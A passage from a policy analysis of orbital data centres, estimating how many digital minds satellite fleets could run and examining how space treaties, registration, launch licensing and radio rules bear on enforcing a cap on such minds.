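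Flipped bits would be common in orbit but mostly harmless. Forethought estimates that a modern AI chip in low orbit would have hundreds a day, and that standard error correction would catch all but one every ten to a hundred years. The remaining errors do little harm to language models, because a model's parameters stay fixed while it runs and the operator can reload them. A digital mind that learned from experience would keep changing, so an uncorrected error might become part of it, and its owner would need to keep recent backups.

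### Running minds and training them

Orbit suits running AI models better than training them. Van Berkel thinks a single satellite could soon hold a model with a trillion parameters and answer requests by itself.

In training, each rack runs its own copy of the model on a different slice of the data, and all the racks average their results after every step. Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks in a building with 8,000 satellites flying a few hundred metres apart, with laser links as fast as Starlink's. When half of the racks send data to the other half, the building's network can carry 28,800 terabytes a second, while the satellites' network can carry 2 to 10, depending on how the satellites are arranged. He concludes that training would cost at least a hundred times as much in orbit, though he calls this a rough indication. Google envisages lasers a hundred times as fast, which would narrow the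 gap but not close it.

A company would therefore probably create a digital mind on the ground and send the finished file to orbit. This gives governments some control over which minds reach orbit, but not much over how many copies run there, since one file can be copied enough times to fill every satellite in the fleet.

### From watts to minds

The number of minds a computer can run equals its power times the operations its chips perform per joule, divided by the operations per second that one mind needs.

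*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses a figure of 10¹² operations per joule for chips. Nvidia's B200 chip is rated at 4 to 40 times that, depending on the precision of the calculations, but in practice much of the energy goes into moving data and cooling, and chips are idle some of the time. Van Berkel's figures for a whole rack imply about four times as many operations per joule as Sharma's.

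The usual starting point for estimating how much computation a mind needs is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods. One was to estimate the arithmetic needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. Another was to scale up to the whole brain from the computation needed to imitate a part that software can already imitate, such as the retina. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software, and that anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is plausible. He gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. He warned that neuroscientists have reached no consensus on the question.

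A satellite with 100 kilowatts of computing uses 10⁵ joules a second, so at Sharma's efficiency it performs 10¹⁷ operations a second. If each mind needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the satellite can run 100 minds. A fleet of a million such satellites would have 100 gigawatts of computing and could run 100 million minds, roughly the population of Vietnam.

| Operations per second for one mind | Instances per 100 kW satellite | Instances per 100 GW fleet |
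|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 10,000 | 10 billion |
| 10¹⁵ (his central estimate) | 100 | 100 million |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of his range) | 1 | 1 million |
| 10²¹ (he thinks a higher figure unlikely) | none, since one mind needs 10,000 satellites | 100 |

These minds would run at human speed. If the hardware needed rises in proportion to speed, the fleet in the second row could instead run a million minds at 100 times that speed.

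The fleet would be enormous by present standards. Sharma puts the average power of all the world's data centres at about 47 gigawatts in 2024, and cites a forecast of about 110 by 2030. A watt runs as many minds in orbit as on the ground, so a cap that excluded a fleet of this size would leave out nearly half of the world's capacity.

No one knows how much computing a digital mind would need. Carlsmith estimated the computing required to match the brain's performance, which may be far less than it takes to emulate a particular person. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes the hardware requirements of emulation as "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy must include. It cites an earlier estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. At the top of that range, emulating one person would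 take ten million times the computing power of the whole fleet.

Memory could be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Sharma estimates that a brain stores about 1,000 terabytes (10¹⁵ bytes). Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, draws about two kilowatts and can read 22 terabytes a second. A 100-kilowatt satellite could power about fifty of these chips, which together would take about a second to read one brain's worth of data. If an emulation had to read all of its data every second, the satellite could run about one mind instead of a hundred. Carlsmith also notes that arithmetic is often not the bottleneck in brain simulations.

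Copies of a single AI model could share one set of parameters, so memory would constrain them less. Gaalema and colleagues calculate that 512 kilowatts of their panels could handle 256 conversations with a language model at once, each producing 553 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, much faster than anyone talks. That is about 50 conversations for every 100 kilowatts, which is near the central estimate for minds, but the similarity is not evidence that a conversation with a language model involves a mind.

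The numbers could also rise considerably. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the same satellite could run 5,000 minds if its chips were as efficient as brains. Even so, demand for digital minds may limit their number before computing power does, as Shiller expects.

### What a mind would cost

At Carlsmith's central estimate and Sharma's efficiency, one mind uses one kilowatt. Forethought's $35 billion per gigawatt then comes to $35,000 per mind over five years, which is $7,000 a year or 80 cents an hour. The cost would be $70 a year if minds need a hundredth as much computing, and $700,000 a year if they need a hundred times as much.

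Running the same mind on the ground would cost about $7,400 a year with the cheapest option, so cost alone gives little reason to move minds to orbit. The cost of orbit matters more as the price of evading a cap on the number of minds. With launch at $250 per kilogram, a mind in orbit would cost about $9,600 a year, some 30% more than on the ground. At today's launch price, it would cost roughly $20,000 a year if a gigawatt of capacity weighs about 41,000 tons, as Forethought's slower forecast implies. That is nearly three times the cost on the ground, but still only a little over $2 an hour.

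A cap that worked on Earth would make evasion more tempting, because it would keep digital workers scarce and so keep up the price of their labour, which is part of its purpose. If digital accountants on Earth charged $20 an hour because the law allowed so few of them, someone running uncapped copies in orbit could charge $10, pay today's launch prices and still make a large profit.

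## Whose law applies to a computer in space?

An operator in orbit could undercut workers on Earth whose numbers are capped only if the cap didn't apply to its satellites, but legally it easily could. The country that registers a satellite has jurisdiction over it, much as a country has jurisdiction over ships that fly its flag, and could limit the number of minds on board. Other countries can claim authority through the company that owns the satellite or the customers who use it. But no treaty obliges any of these countries to set a limit, and a country that set one might have no practical way to enforce it.

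### What the treaties say

Most of the rules come from the Outer Space Treaty and two later agreements that add detail, the Liability Convention (1972) and the Registration Convention (1976). Diplomats wrote all three (collected in United Nations, 2002) with governments in mind. As Larsen noted in *The Draft Space Protocol and Jurisdiction over Commercial Space Assets* (2011), private companies later took over some space activity, but the treaties did not change.

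Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states from claiming any part of space as their territory, whether by declaring sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. So no state can annex an orbit and apply its laws to everyone there. A satellite in low Earth orbit passes over dozens of countries a day, but none of them gains authority over it as a result.

Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space as well as for what their governments do. Private activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The treaty doesn't define "appropriate", which could mean the state where the company is incorporated, the state that registered the satellite or the state that launched it. According to the Disruptive Competition Project's *Space-based Data Centers*, it is usually read as the state where the operator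 is registered. The appropriate state must ensure that the company complies with the treaty, but the treaty doesn't limit how many programs a satellite may run, so a state could meet this duty in full and still allow a company to run a billion copies of a program.

Article VII makes every launching state liable for damage caused by the object it launches. A launching state is any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or lends its territory or facility for it, so one satellite can have several. Under the Liability Convention, these states must pay for damage a satellite causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if nobody was careless. If the satellite hits another state's satellite in space, they must pay only if they, or people they are responsible for, were at fault. The victim's government can claim the whole sum from any one of the launching states, which then divide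 the cost among themselves.

The convention defines damage as death, injury, or lost or damaged property. Breaking a copy cap causes none of these, so the liability rules would not apply. The rules might still matter to the minds, because the fault rule covers "persons or property on board" a satellite. If a careless operator destroyed a satellite running ten thousand minds, the compensation could depend on whether the states settling the claim regarded the minds as persons or as property.

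Article VIII matters most for a cap on digital minds. The state that has a satellite on its register keeps jurisdiction and control over it and over "any personnel thereof". Lawyers could argue about whether digital minds count as personnel, but the state would have authority over the machine that runs them either way. Under the same article, sending an object into space doesn't change who owns it.

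Under the Registration Convention, only a launching state can be the state of registry. If there are several launching states, they choose one together, and they can make separate agreements about jurisdiction and control. The state of registry then tells the UN the launching states, the satellite's name or number, the date and place of launch, the orbit and the satellite's "general function". An entry such as "data processing" would probably satisfy the last requirement, but it wouldn't show whether the satellite ran any digital minds or how many.

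### Is orbit a legal vacuum?

Some writers think these rules are so out of date that computers in orbit will escape the law. In the JURIST commentary *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), Vishal Sharma calls them "Legal Ghost Ships". Sharma argues that the United States has jurisdiction over an American satellite, while European or Indian privacy law may cover the data on it. A court on Earth can't seize a server in orbit, and the launching state has no treaty obligation to enforce another country's privacy law. Sharma concludes that such computers will be permanently offshore, beyond any audit or subpoena.

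Lupi and de Sá e Frade (2026), lawyers in Lisbon writing for the International Bar Association, argue in *In orbit* that orbital data centres operate in a physical vacuum "but not in a regulatory vacuum". They think companies are more likely to face too many regulators than too few. They advise operators to start with the state of registry, whose rules on licensing, data protection and cybersecurity apply first. Telecoms law, financial regulation and the EU's AI Act may apply as well.

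Both sides have a point, because the power to make a rule is different from the power to enforce it. Lawyers call the first prescriptive jurisdiction and the second enforcement jurisdiction (Giannoni-Crystal, 2026, *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?*). In 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese chatbot service DeepSeek to suspend its data processing. DeepSeek, which had no presence in the EU, didn't cooperate. Its app disappeared from the app stores, but Italians could still use the website. The EU's data protection board has said that enforcing EU rules against companies with no property there seems "very difficult, if not impossible".

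Italy's problem in that case was that DeepSeek had nothing in Europe to seize. SpaceX, by contrast, has factories, launch pads and thousands of employees in the United States. An American court could order the company to hand over Starmind's records, and fine it or jail its executives if they refused. The operator's home state can therefore enforce a subpoena for data on an orbital computer, but a country where the operator owns nothing has almost no way to do so.

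Giannoni-Crystal expects that operators will keep ground stations, assets or customers in some country for the near future, so enforcement will still be possible there. She thinks enforcement could fail later if links between satellites made ground stations less necessary and an operator could cut its ties to any country that might regulate it.

### Hardware, data and software

The hardware normally has one state of registry, but several countries' laws may apply to its data and software. LaRivee and Petit (2026), in *In space, everyone can hear you stream*, note that the treaties cover objects that states launch, but data is not launched. The same would be true of a digital mind transmitted as a file. LaRivee and Petit conclude that no legal framework determines who owns such data, how companies may use it or where it may go, and they fear that space could become "a tax haven for data".

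The space treaties don't settle who owns data, but other law does apply to it. A program has to run on some machine, and the state of registry has jurisdiction over that machine. Many privacy laws also depend on whose data is involved rather than where the equipment is. If hackers steal a New Yorker's personal information from a computer in orbit, New York's law on reporting data breaches could apply just as if the computer were in New Jersey.

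The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes much further. Giannoni-Crystal lists four grounds on which it could cover a computer in space:

- the operator has an establishment in the EU, even a small one;
- it offers goods or services to people in the EU, for example by advertising in German and taking payment in euros;
- it monitors the behaviour of people there;
- an EU member state's law applies under international law, as it arguably would on a satellite that France had registered.

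No European court has ruled on the last of these for a satellite. It is also unclear whether sending a European's data to a foreign-registered satellite counts as exporting it, which would require extra safeguards.

A legislature could write a copy cap on similar grounds. It could limit the instances that run on satellites its country registers, that its companies run anywhere, and that serve its residents. One digital mind might then count towards three countries' caps. This would be inconvenient, but the caps need not conflict, because each sets only a maximum and an operator could stay under all of them. Privacy laws, by contrast, can contradict each other, as when one country demands data that another forbids a company to disclose.

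The law would also have to assign responsibility for each instance. Companies often rent computing power, and the owner of a satellite might not know what its customers were running. If the cap applied only to the owners of minds, a satellite operator could rent computing power to anyone without checking what they ran. If it applied only to satellite operators, a company could spread its minds over twenty operators, each of which would stay under the limit.

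### One satellite, four states

Suppose a company in state A buys a launch from state B, registers its satellite in state C, and runs a thousand minds for customers in state D.

The registration may already be invalid. C can register the satellite only if C is a launching state, and so far it has not launched the satellite, paid for the launch or provided a launch site. The company could try to fix this by setting up a subsidiary in C to buy the launch, if C's government were willing to treat the purchase as its own. C would then share the liability for any damage. A's status is also uncertain, because the convention refers to a state that procures a launch and doesn't specify whether a private company's purchase counts.

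If C's registration is valid, each of the four states has some basis for a cap.

| State | Connection | What its cap could cover | How it could enforce the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | home of the company | everything the company runs | fines, prosecutions, orders to the staff who control the satellite |
| B | launch | whatever the company agreed to before launch | refusing the next launch, suing over a broken contract |
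| C | registry | everything that runs on the satellite | withdrawing a licence, seizing whatever the company owns in C |
| D | customers | services sold to its residents | banning sales, blocking payments |

C has the clearest legal authority over the satellite but may struggle to enforce it. Suppose C sets a cap of 500 and orders the company to shut down half of its minds. If the subsidiary in C is only a registered address, the company can ignore the order. Article VIII gives C the right to control the satellite, but C would also need the codes and antennas to send it commands.

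A has a much better chance of enforcing a cap, because its police can enter the control room. A can impose its own cap if it has one. Otherwise, C could ask A for help, but the treaties don't clearly require A to enforce C's limit. The company might respond to a cap in A by moving its staff and headquarters to another country. That would be expensive, but easier than moving a satellite factory.

B has the most control before launch, when it can still refuse. Afterwards it remains liable for damage but has little control over what the satellite does.

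D can cut the company's income by banning sales from operators that exceed 500 instances. The ban could be very effective if D's residents buy most of the minds' work, but if they buy only a tenth of it, the company may leave the market. D would also have to find out how many instances were running, and it would have less access to the company's records than A would.

The projects planned today are simpler. SpaceX is an American company that launches its own rockets from American soil and holds an American licence for Starmind, so A, B and C would all be the United States for its satellites. All but about ten of the planned satellites that Shi and Christensen counted belong to American or Chinese operators. If the United States and China both adopted a cap on copies for their companies in space, the cap would cover nearly all the satellites announced so far.

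### Selling the satellite

Suppose the company in A sells the satellite, already in orbit, to a company in state E. The buyer gets the passwords and moves the control room to E. The launching states don't change, because the conventions define them by who took part in the launch. B and C would still be liable if the satellite hit something twenty years later, and so would A if it was a launching state.

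The registration can't transfer to E with the sale either. E did not launch the satellite, procure the launch or provide the launch site, so it can't become the state of registry under the Registration Convention. C therefore keeps jurisdiction and control on paper, while the people who control the satellite work in E. The "appropriate" state under Article VI is now probably E, since the operator is one of its companies. If E has no copy cap, the new owner could start as many instances as the chips could run. C could object, but it would have even less power over the new owner than over the old one, which at least had a subsidiary in C.

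C and E could agree to let E supervise the satellite, but the convention doesn't require them to. If, when it registered the satellite, C had made any sale subject to its approval, it could insist on such an agreement, or on a cap, before the buyer took over. A sale to a buyer in a launching state would be easier to handle, because the launching states could agree to move the registration to that state.

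*Article VIII*, a commentary by Schmidt-Tedd and Mick, distinguishes a sale in orbit from delivery in orbit, in which a customer takes over a new satellite once it is in space. If the customer ordered the satellite before launch, the customer's state has a better argument that it helped to procure the launch and may register the satellite. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) includes transfers of ownership among the activities that registration must keep up with.

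A buyer could also avoid the question by buying the company that owns the satellite. LaRivee and Petit report that investors from the Gulf states bought an estimated $15–17 billion of shares in SpaceX's $85 billion stock market listing. They don't think these shares give the investors explicit control, but a purchase large enough to give control would leave the register unchanged. They want the American committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks to pay more attention to space companies.

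### Could satellites fly flags of convenience?

Shipowners have long registered their ships in countries where they do little other business, for the low taxes and light rules. This practice, known as using a flag of convenience, has given Panama and Liberia some of the largest fleets in the world. The Disruptive Competition Project warns that space companies may do the same and wants Congress to prevent it. A small country could earn fees by registering orbital computers without limiting how many copies of digital minds they run.

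A small country that registered satellites would take on more risk than Panama does by registering ships. When a private ship under Panama's flag sinks another ship, the owner and the insurers pay, not Panama. A satellite's state of registry has to be a launching state, so it could owe compensation for a collision in orbit or a death on the ground. The other launching states remain liable too, so if the satellite destroyed a street in Lisbon, Portugal could demand the full amount from the richest launching state. States with launch industries therefore have good reason to ask who is using their rockets and where those customers register their satellites.

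Satellite owners also have fewer registries to choose from than shipowners. A shipowner can move a ship to a new registry when the old one becomes stricter, but a satellite's registration can move only between its launching states.

But liability would not stop a permissive state from attracting digital minds. The state would be paying for damage from collisions and falling debris, and it could regulate both strictly without limiting the number of copies. It could also make the operator buy insurance, which need not cost more for a satellite with a million minds on board than for one that runs weather forecasts, because the first is no more likely to hit anything.

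Shipping also has a safeguard that satellites lack, because ships have to visit ports, where inspectors from other countries can board them and detain those that break the rules. The law of the sea also requires a "genuine link" between a ship and the country whose flag it flies, although some registers require very little. The Outer Space Treaty doesn't mention this principle, and Schmidt-Tedd and Mick ask whether it applies to satellites.

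A state could also stay outside the treaties, which bind only the countries that join, or leave the Outer Space Treaty a year after giving notice. But a company would still need a rocket, and if the rocket came from a member state, that state would be a launching state and liable for any damage. Some countries also fail to register their satellites, which is a problem of compliance rather than a gap in the law.

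### Extending national law to orbit

Countries already apply some of their ordinary laws in space. A US patent normally applies only within the United States, but under 35 U.S.C. 105, which Congress added in 1990, an invention made, used or sold on a space object under US jurisdiction or control counts as made, used or sold in the United States. The section exempts objects that an international agreement treats differently. It also exempts objects on a foreign register, unless the United States and the foreign state have agreed otherwise.

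Congress could write a copy cap in the same way, by declaring that an instance on an American satellite counts as an instance in the United States. If it also copied the exemption for foreign registers, an American company could escape the cap by registering its satellites in another country. The GDPR avoids this loophole because it can apply to a company on several grounds that don't depend on where its equipment is registered.

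Legislators who cap the number of digital minds would be wise to state that the cap applies in orbit. The Disruptive Competition Project says the general assumption in the United States has been that rules for an activity on the ground also apply to the same activity in space. But American courts usually presume that a statute applies only within the country's borders unless Congress says otherwise, as it did for patents in space. If a cap didn't mention orbit, a company with a billion dollars' worth of minds there would certainly test in court whether it applied.

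Several countries' laws apply aboard the International Space Station. Giannoni-Crystal explains that under the partners' 1998 agreement, each partner keeps jurisdiction and control over its own modules and personnel. For patents, the agreement treats work done in a module as done in the territory of the state that registered the module. An astronaut who invents something in the Japanese laboratory has therefore invented it in Japan under patent law.

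That arrangement works because astronauts and experiments move slowly and everyone knows where they are. If several countries built a computing station in the same way, load-balancing software could move a digital mind from a Japanese rack to an American one in a fraction of a second. The same could happen in a constellation whose satellites were registered in different countries. A mind could change jurisdictions thousands of times a day, and each country might find itself under its cap whenever it checked. The partners would need a single count for the whole system, or a cap on how many minds each owner could run, wherever they ran.

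### The American gap and the European draft

The dispute over Starmind showed a gap in American regulation of space. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *Director Jordan Testifies on OSC's "Space Commerce Certification"*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates launch and re-entry, the FCC regulates radio transmissions, and the Department of Commerce regulates satellites that observe the Earth. The office's director, Taylor Jordan, told Congress that this system was not designed for new activities such as orbital data centres. *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) reports that several Congresses and administrations have failed to agree on how to fill the gap.

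The Office of Space Commerce has since moved closer to issuing the voluntary certificate it proposed. Morgan Lewis' *OSC Moves Ahead with Certification Framework for Novel Commercial Space Missions* (2026) describes a July announcement that the office would invite the first applications. In November the office chose four companies for a pilot, according to its *Space Commerce Certification* page.

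The certificate would be a poor basis for a copy cap. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, lists orbital computing among the activities the certificate could cover, but says the proposal presumes approval and allows refusal only for a limited set of reasons. An operator that expected trouble over its digital minds could choose not to apply. The Office of Space Commerce's proposal, *Space Commerce Certification* (2026), also suggests that the FAA and the FCC could waive parts of their own reviews for certified companies, which might then face less scrutiny overall.

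Agencies would have trouble filling the gap. In its 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The Disruptive Competition Project notes that leaders of the House Science Committee have questioned the FCC's authority over safety and traffic in space. That makes it even less likely that the FCC could limit copies without a new law.

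The European Commission proposed the EU Space Act in June 2025 (Nacimiento 2026, *EU Space Act*) to give all EU members one set of rules. It deals with safety, cybersecurity and sustainability, and Lupi and de Sá e Frade don't expect it to regulate orbital data centres specifically. But Article 27 of the draft would allow certain providers to supply space-based data in the EU only if the data came from satellites on a Union register. The definition of such data is broad enough that it might include the output of a computer in orbit.

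This would give European governments a stronger form of the power that state D has in the example. They could set conditions for foreign satellites without launching or registering any themselves. If the EU ever adopted a copy cap, it could require compliance for entry on the register, and any operator that wanted European customers would have to comply.

The Act is still a draft. In May 2026, member states had not agreed on its scope, its treatment of satellites with both civil and military uses, or who should administer it, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026). Agence Europe's *Member States note progress on Space Act* reported that the EU's space commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, hoped for an agreement by the end of the year. That now looks optimistic, because a European Parliament committee approved its version only in November, by 72 votes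 to one, and backed opening negotiations with the member states, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU 'Space Act' as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026).

The committee also wants to make access harder for foreign operators. The draft lets them into the European market if the EU judges their home country's rules to be equivalent to its own. Under the committee's version, such a decision would last four years, with one possible one-year extension, and would depend on the other country opening its market to European operators.

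Faleti (2026), in *US Sends Team to Challenge Proposed EU Space Act Over Extraterritorial Reach*, reports that American officials have objected to the Act's reach beyond Europe and to the demand for reciprocity. If the United States resists European safety and cybersecurity rules for American satellites, it is unlikely to accept a European limit on how many digital minds those satellites may run, unless it has already adopted a similar limit.

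## Could launch licensing keep computing hardware under Earth's rules?

Until somebody can make chips off Earth, every computer in orbit has to launch from Earth, and a government can refuse to allow the launch. American regulators already review commercial satellites before launch, but they don't ask what software the satellites will run. Their reviews could limit how much computing hardware reaches orbit, but couldn't directly limit the number of minds running on it, because an operator can upload new software at any time.

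### What American regulators check

A company that wants to launch a rocket from the United States needs a licence from the FAA under rules called Part 450. The FAA considers the safety of the flight, its effect on the environment and whether the company could pay for any damage. It also carries out policy and payload reviews.

The policy review covers the launch itself. The company describes the rocket and its flight path, and names any foreign owner with a stake of 10% or more. The FAA then decides whether the launch would endanger US national security, foreign policy or international obligations, according to its guidance for applicants (FAA, 2023).

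The payload review covers what the rocket carries. Under eCFR's *Payload review and determination*, the payload's owner must have every other licence the law requires, and the launch must not endanger public health and safety, property, national security, foreign policy or international obligations. The applicant states the payload's function, size, weight, composition, owner, orbit, expected lifetime and intended operations, along with any hazardous materials. The list doesn't include the number of chips or the programs they will run. An applicant could accurately describe a satellite's intended operations as "processing data for customers" whether it ran chatbots or digital minds.

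The FAA asks how the satellite encrypts its data and commands, out of concern that hackers might take control of it. An applicant that uses a standard method only has to name it. The same encryption would make it harder for a regulator to find out what the computer was doing.

Before deciding, the FAA consults the Defense Department about security and the State Department about treaties and foreign policy, and often NASA and the intelligence agencies too. The Secretary of Transportation makes the final decision. Officials have some discretion because the criteria for approval "are not detailed", according to the guidance. A determined government might refuse a launch by arguing that a huge population of digital minds endangers national security. The company would probably sue, and since *Loper Bright* the courts would not defer to the FAA's reading of an unclear law.

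Congress could give the FAA much firmer grounds for refusing a launch without changing the payload rule. If Congress created a licence for running digital minds in orbit, the existing rule would require a payload's owner to have it before launch. If the United States joined a treaty that capped copies, the FAA could refuse a launch that would break the treaty, because the rule already covers international obligations.

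### Radio licences, exports and frequencies

A commercial satellite also needs a radio licence from the FCC. The FCC asks which frequencies the satellite will use, whether it will interfere with others, where it will orbit and how the operator will dispose of it. It can refuse an application that breaks its technical rules or doesn't serve the public interest. It declined to consider even astronomy when it licensed Starmind, although the public interest sounds broad enough to include almost anything.

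New rules make refusal less likely. In July 2026 the FCC (2026) set fixed criteria for when a licence serves the public interest, and described the exceptional circumstances that call for a closer look. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls this a "default to yes", meaning that an application that complies with the rules is presumed to serve the public interest. Most applications get a 15-day public notice period, followed by ten days for responses to any petitions and five for replies. Someone who objected to a fleet of digital minds would have about two weeks to file a petition, and could not cite a rule about digital minds because there isn't one.

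The FAA doesn't assess the dangers of payloads that the US government owns or operates, and Breaking Defense (2026) notes that the FCC doesn't license satellites owned by the Defense Department. Neither agency could therefore use these reviews to stop the military from running a million digital analysts on its own satellites. A cap on digital minds that relied on these reviews would need a separate rule for the government.

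Export controls cover hardware and technology that go abroad. American law does not treat a launch as an export, so a satellite launched from Florida needs no export licence to enter orbit. An American company that ships a satellite to a foreign launch site may need one. Officials consider the technology, the recipient and the likely use, and can refuse a licence if the shipment would harm national security or foreign policy. They do not consider how many copies of a program the satellite will run, but the controls could still support a cap on digital minds by preventing a company from taking its chips to a country with looser rules. The United States has used these controls for more than two decades to keep American satellites off Chinese rockets.

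Countries also coordinate frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. A government submits its operators' plans, other governments can object that the signals would interfere with theirs, and the parties negotiate a solution, which the ITU records. The ITU can't stop a launch, and it doesn't consider what the satellite computes.

### How China's launch permits compare

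China's interim rules for civil launches, issued in 2002, require a permit for each project. The project must not endanger national security, harm the national interest or conflict with China's foreign policy or treaties. These grounds for refusal are about as broad as the American ones and don't mention software either. The permit requirement also covers satellites that Chinese owners launch from other countries. An American company that buys a foreign launch still needs its FCC licence and perhaps an export licence, but the FAA's payload review may not apply.

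The Chinese government has another advantage. State-owned companies build most of the country's large rockets, so it could decline to provide one. But it would often be refusing its own projects. For example, the provincial government of Zhejiang helped to found Zhejiang Lab, one of the two partners in the Three-Body constellation. A state that owns both the rocket and part of the computer can easily enforce a cap or ignore it.

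### Attaching a cap to a launch

The simplest method would be to make operators declare how much computing power each payload carries. The FAA already collects each payload's weight and composition, and could also ask for the number and type of chips. It can also review a whole class of payloads at once and then verify each one before launch, which would suit a company that makes thousands of identical satellites. An inspector could open a few at the factory and count the chips.

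Suppose the law allows a company one million minds. At the central estimates used earlier, each mind needs one kilowatt, so the regulator would permit one gigawatt of computing. SpaceX's AI1 satellites would use 120 kilowatts each, so the company could launch about 8,300 of them. After that, the FAA would refuse to license more until the company retired some.

This would limit hardware quite precisely but minds only loosely. If programmers later found a way to run the same mind on a hundredth of the computing power, the company could run 100 million minds without launching any more hardware. Regulators could set the original limit a hundred times lower to allow for this, but that would block an enormous number of ordinary computers to prevent something that might never happen.

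A stricter method would use certified hardware. The chips might run only programs that a regulator had approved and digitally signed, or contain a meter that stopped instances from starting beyond a fixed number. One advantage of orbit is that the owner can't open the case and tamper with the meter once an inspector has sealed the satellite and it has launched. Forethought makes a similar point about theft, expecting orbital data centres to nearly eliminate threats from insiders and people with physical access.

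The regulator couldn't open the case either, so it would have to trust a meter that nobody could examine again. Engineers would want to correct faults by radio, but anyone who obtained the codes could disable the meter the same way. If the computer shuts down when the meter breaks, a stray particle of radiation could stop a hundred minds that had broken no rule, but if it keeps running, the owner could benefit from a fault. An owner might also hide several minds inside one approved program, because the meter would need a definition of an instance and philosophers have not yet agreed on one.

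The regulator could instead attach conditions that continue to apply after launch. The FCC already requires SpaceX to report on Starmind twice a year, including the number of satellites that communicated with Earth, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*. To enforce a copy cap, the regulator could require the same reports to include the number of instances. The company would count its own digital minds, but it would risk losing its licence and future launches if it were caught lying.

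### Software can follow later

A launch review's main weakness is that it happens before the computer has done any work. A satellite could pass its payload review with weather software and receive a digital mind later. Operators routinely send software to satellites. When Russia jammed Starlink over Ukraine in 2022, SpaceX responded with software updates that made the signals hop between frequencies.

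The files would have to be sent only once, and sending them would not take long. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. According to Forethought, today's laser links between satellites carry up to 100 gigabits a second, and at that top speed the model would take 80 seconds to send. If Sharma's estimate of the brain's storage is right, an emulation of a human brain might take up 1,000 terabytes, which would take about 22 hours to send over the same link.

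A payload review can therefore show only how many minds a computer could run, not how many it will run. That capacity depends on software that may not exist yet.

### The launch ceiling

Launch licensing would be most useful for limiting the amount of computing hardware in space. According to Forethought, Starship is the only rocket on course to lift large numbers of computers cheaply. China's Long March 9 would carry 150 tons to low orbit and is due to first fly between 2030 and 2033. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tons, and the company shelved its work on a reusable upper stage. Forethought estimates that Starship's competitors are three to five years behind.

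Canales counts a ceiling of 145 Starship launches a year, which hasn't changed since Forethought reported it in May. It allows 25 from SpaceX's Starbase site in Texas, 44 from the Kennedy Space Center in Florida and 76 from a pad at nearby Cape Canaveral. SpaceX can't use all of these yet. In October, Bower (2026) reported in *SpaceX aiming for up to 76 Starship launches a year in Florida* that the company was applying for its FAA licence at Cape Canaveral.

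SpaceX has asked to raise the limit on Starship launches in Texas from 25 to 456 a year (Wall, *SpaceX wants to launch Starship more than 450 times per year*, 2026). The FAA opened a review of the plan in October with its *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), and Jspace News' *FAA extends Starbase comments on SpaceX Starship plan* (2026) gives 7 December as the deadline for comments. The first of two phases would allow 100 launches a year, according to IT之家's *SpaceX计划将得州星舰发射频次提升至每年456次* (2026). SpaceX has also discussed 10,000 launches a year and told the FAA that the obstacle is airspace rules rather than rockets, as TecStudio's *SpaceX diz à FAA que regras de espaço aéreo, e não foguetes* (2026) reports.

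If every Starship carried fifty AI1 satellites, each launch would add six megawatts of computing, enough for about 6,000 minds at one kilowatt each.

| Launch limit | Launches a year | Satellites a year | Computing added a year | Minds it could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current ceiling | 145 | 7,250 | 0.9 GW | 870,000 |
| First phase in Texas | 220 | 11,000 | 1.3 GW | 1.3 million |
| Full Texas request | 576 | 28,800 | 3.5 GW | 3.5 million |
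| SpaceX's long-term figure | 10,000 | 500,000 | 60 GW | 60 million |

Forethought assumes heavier satellites and estimates that 145 launches would add about half a gigawatt a year. Actual additions would be smaller, because Starship also has to carry Starlink satellites and fly missions to the Moon. Starship had flown only three times in 2026 by mid-October, so the ceiling isn't currently limiting SpaceX.

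Regulators set these limits to protect wildlife, neighbours and air traffic, not to restrict computing. A future government could still use similar limits to slow the growth of a digital population while it decided how to respond.

Launch licensing would be much less useful against a small population of digital minds. At two tons per satellite, one New Glenn rocket could carry 22 AI1 satellites, enough for about 2,600 minds. That many would hardly affect wages or elections, but they would matter a great deal if the law allowed none, as Saad proposes for now, or if all of them were miserable.

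### Would a government refuse?

A cap would be easy to police because the FAA would have to watch only three launch sites, all in the United States and all used by SpaceX. Starship is the largest rocket ever flown, so nobody can launch one secretly. If SpaceX broke a cap, the agency could refuse its next computing payload. It could also threaten the company's other launches, and losing those would cost SpaceX far more than any fine.

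A condition on SpaceX's launches would also affect its competitors. Tokos notes that OneWeb and Amazon Leo, Starlink's main rivals, already depend on SpaceX to launch their satellites. They have few alternatives. A failure took the Vulcan rocket out of service in November 2026, and Canales writes that Amazon had planned to launch nearly half of its constellation on Vulcan. If SpaceX could carry only computers that complied with a cap, most of the market outside China would have to comply.

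But SpaceX also owns xAI, which develops the AI model Grok. If the government relied on SpaceX to check its customers' satellites, the company would be inspecting its rivals' digital minds while running its own. It could enforce the cap strictly against rivals and ask for exceptions for itself. Even a fair cap might help SpaceX if it had already filled its fleet, because the cap would stop others from catching up.

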